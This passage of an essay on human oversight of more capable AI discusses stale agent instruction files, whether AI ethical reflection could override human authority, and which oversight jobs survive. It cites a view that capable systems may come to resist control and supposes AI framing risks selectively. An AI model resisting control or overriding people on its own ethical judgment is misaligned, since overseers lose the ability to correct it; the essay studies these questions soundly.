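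Written rules also go out of date. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found that nearly half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that mentioned locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist. This suggests that approving a rule once isn't enough, though it doesn't prove that the instructions were wrong.

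The claim about authority is ethical, so a more capable AI wouldn't refute it. An accountant knows more about tax than her client, but the client still decides whether to sell his house. An essay published by Forethought takes a different view of AI systems that reflect on ethics better than people do. It argues that if some things are objectively valuable, we should pursue them even when they conflict with what we want, and that if nothing is, such systems would simply produce an upgraded version of human values.

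That argument is strongest if human authority matters only because it leads to good decisions. Many people think it also matters because those who have to live under a decision have a claim to take part in making it. Even someone who cares only about good decisions needs grounds for believing that the AI's ethical reflection has gone well, and the search for those grounds restarts the regress.

### What is left of the three jobs

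When the AI knows more than its human overseer, fact-checking suffers more than the overseer's other two jobs. People can still check a factorization by multiplying the factors, test a monitor by planting errors for it to find, or try out a plan that is easy to reverse. Although they can't personally vouch for most of the work, they can vouch for the tests that an AI overseer has passed and for how closely those tests resemble its current work.

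People can still supply the values, but they depend on the AI to describe the options. It might tell the reservoir panel that a plan carries a 1% chance of flooding each year, or that a family with a 30-year mortgage has a 26% chance of being flooded before paying it off. Both statements are true, but they could lead the panel to opposite decisions. The panel could ask for both, or ask two AI systems to argue for opposite decisions, provided it knows there is more than one way to describe the risk.

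Authority is the part of human oversight that survives best, since even an official who understands little of a plan can refuse anything irreversible or insist on a smaller trial. Redwood Research would keep people in charge of long-run decisions about values, such as how Earth should be governed, and would keep the AI systems open to correction by some group of people. But in the same post, Redwood expects that people will eventually be unable to control sufficiently capable systems that resist control. From then on, human authority would last only as long as the systems complied with it, and people would need to have judged correctly, while they still could, that the systems would keep complying.

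*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might hand decisions back to people, so it recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place. Those institutions would need people who still know how to make the decisions.
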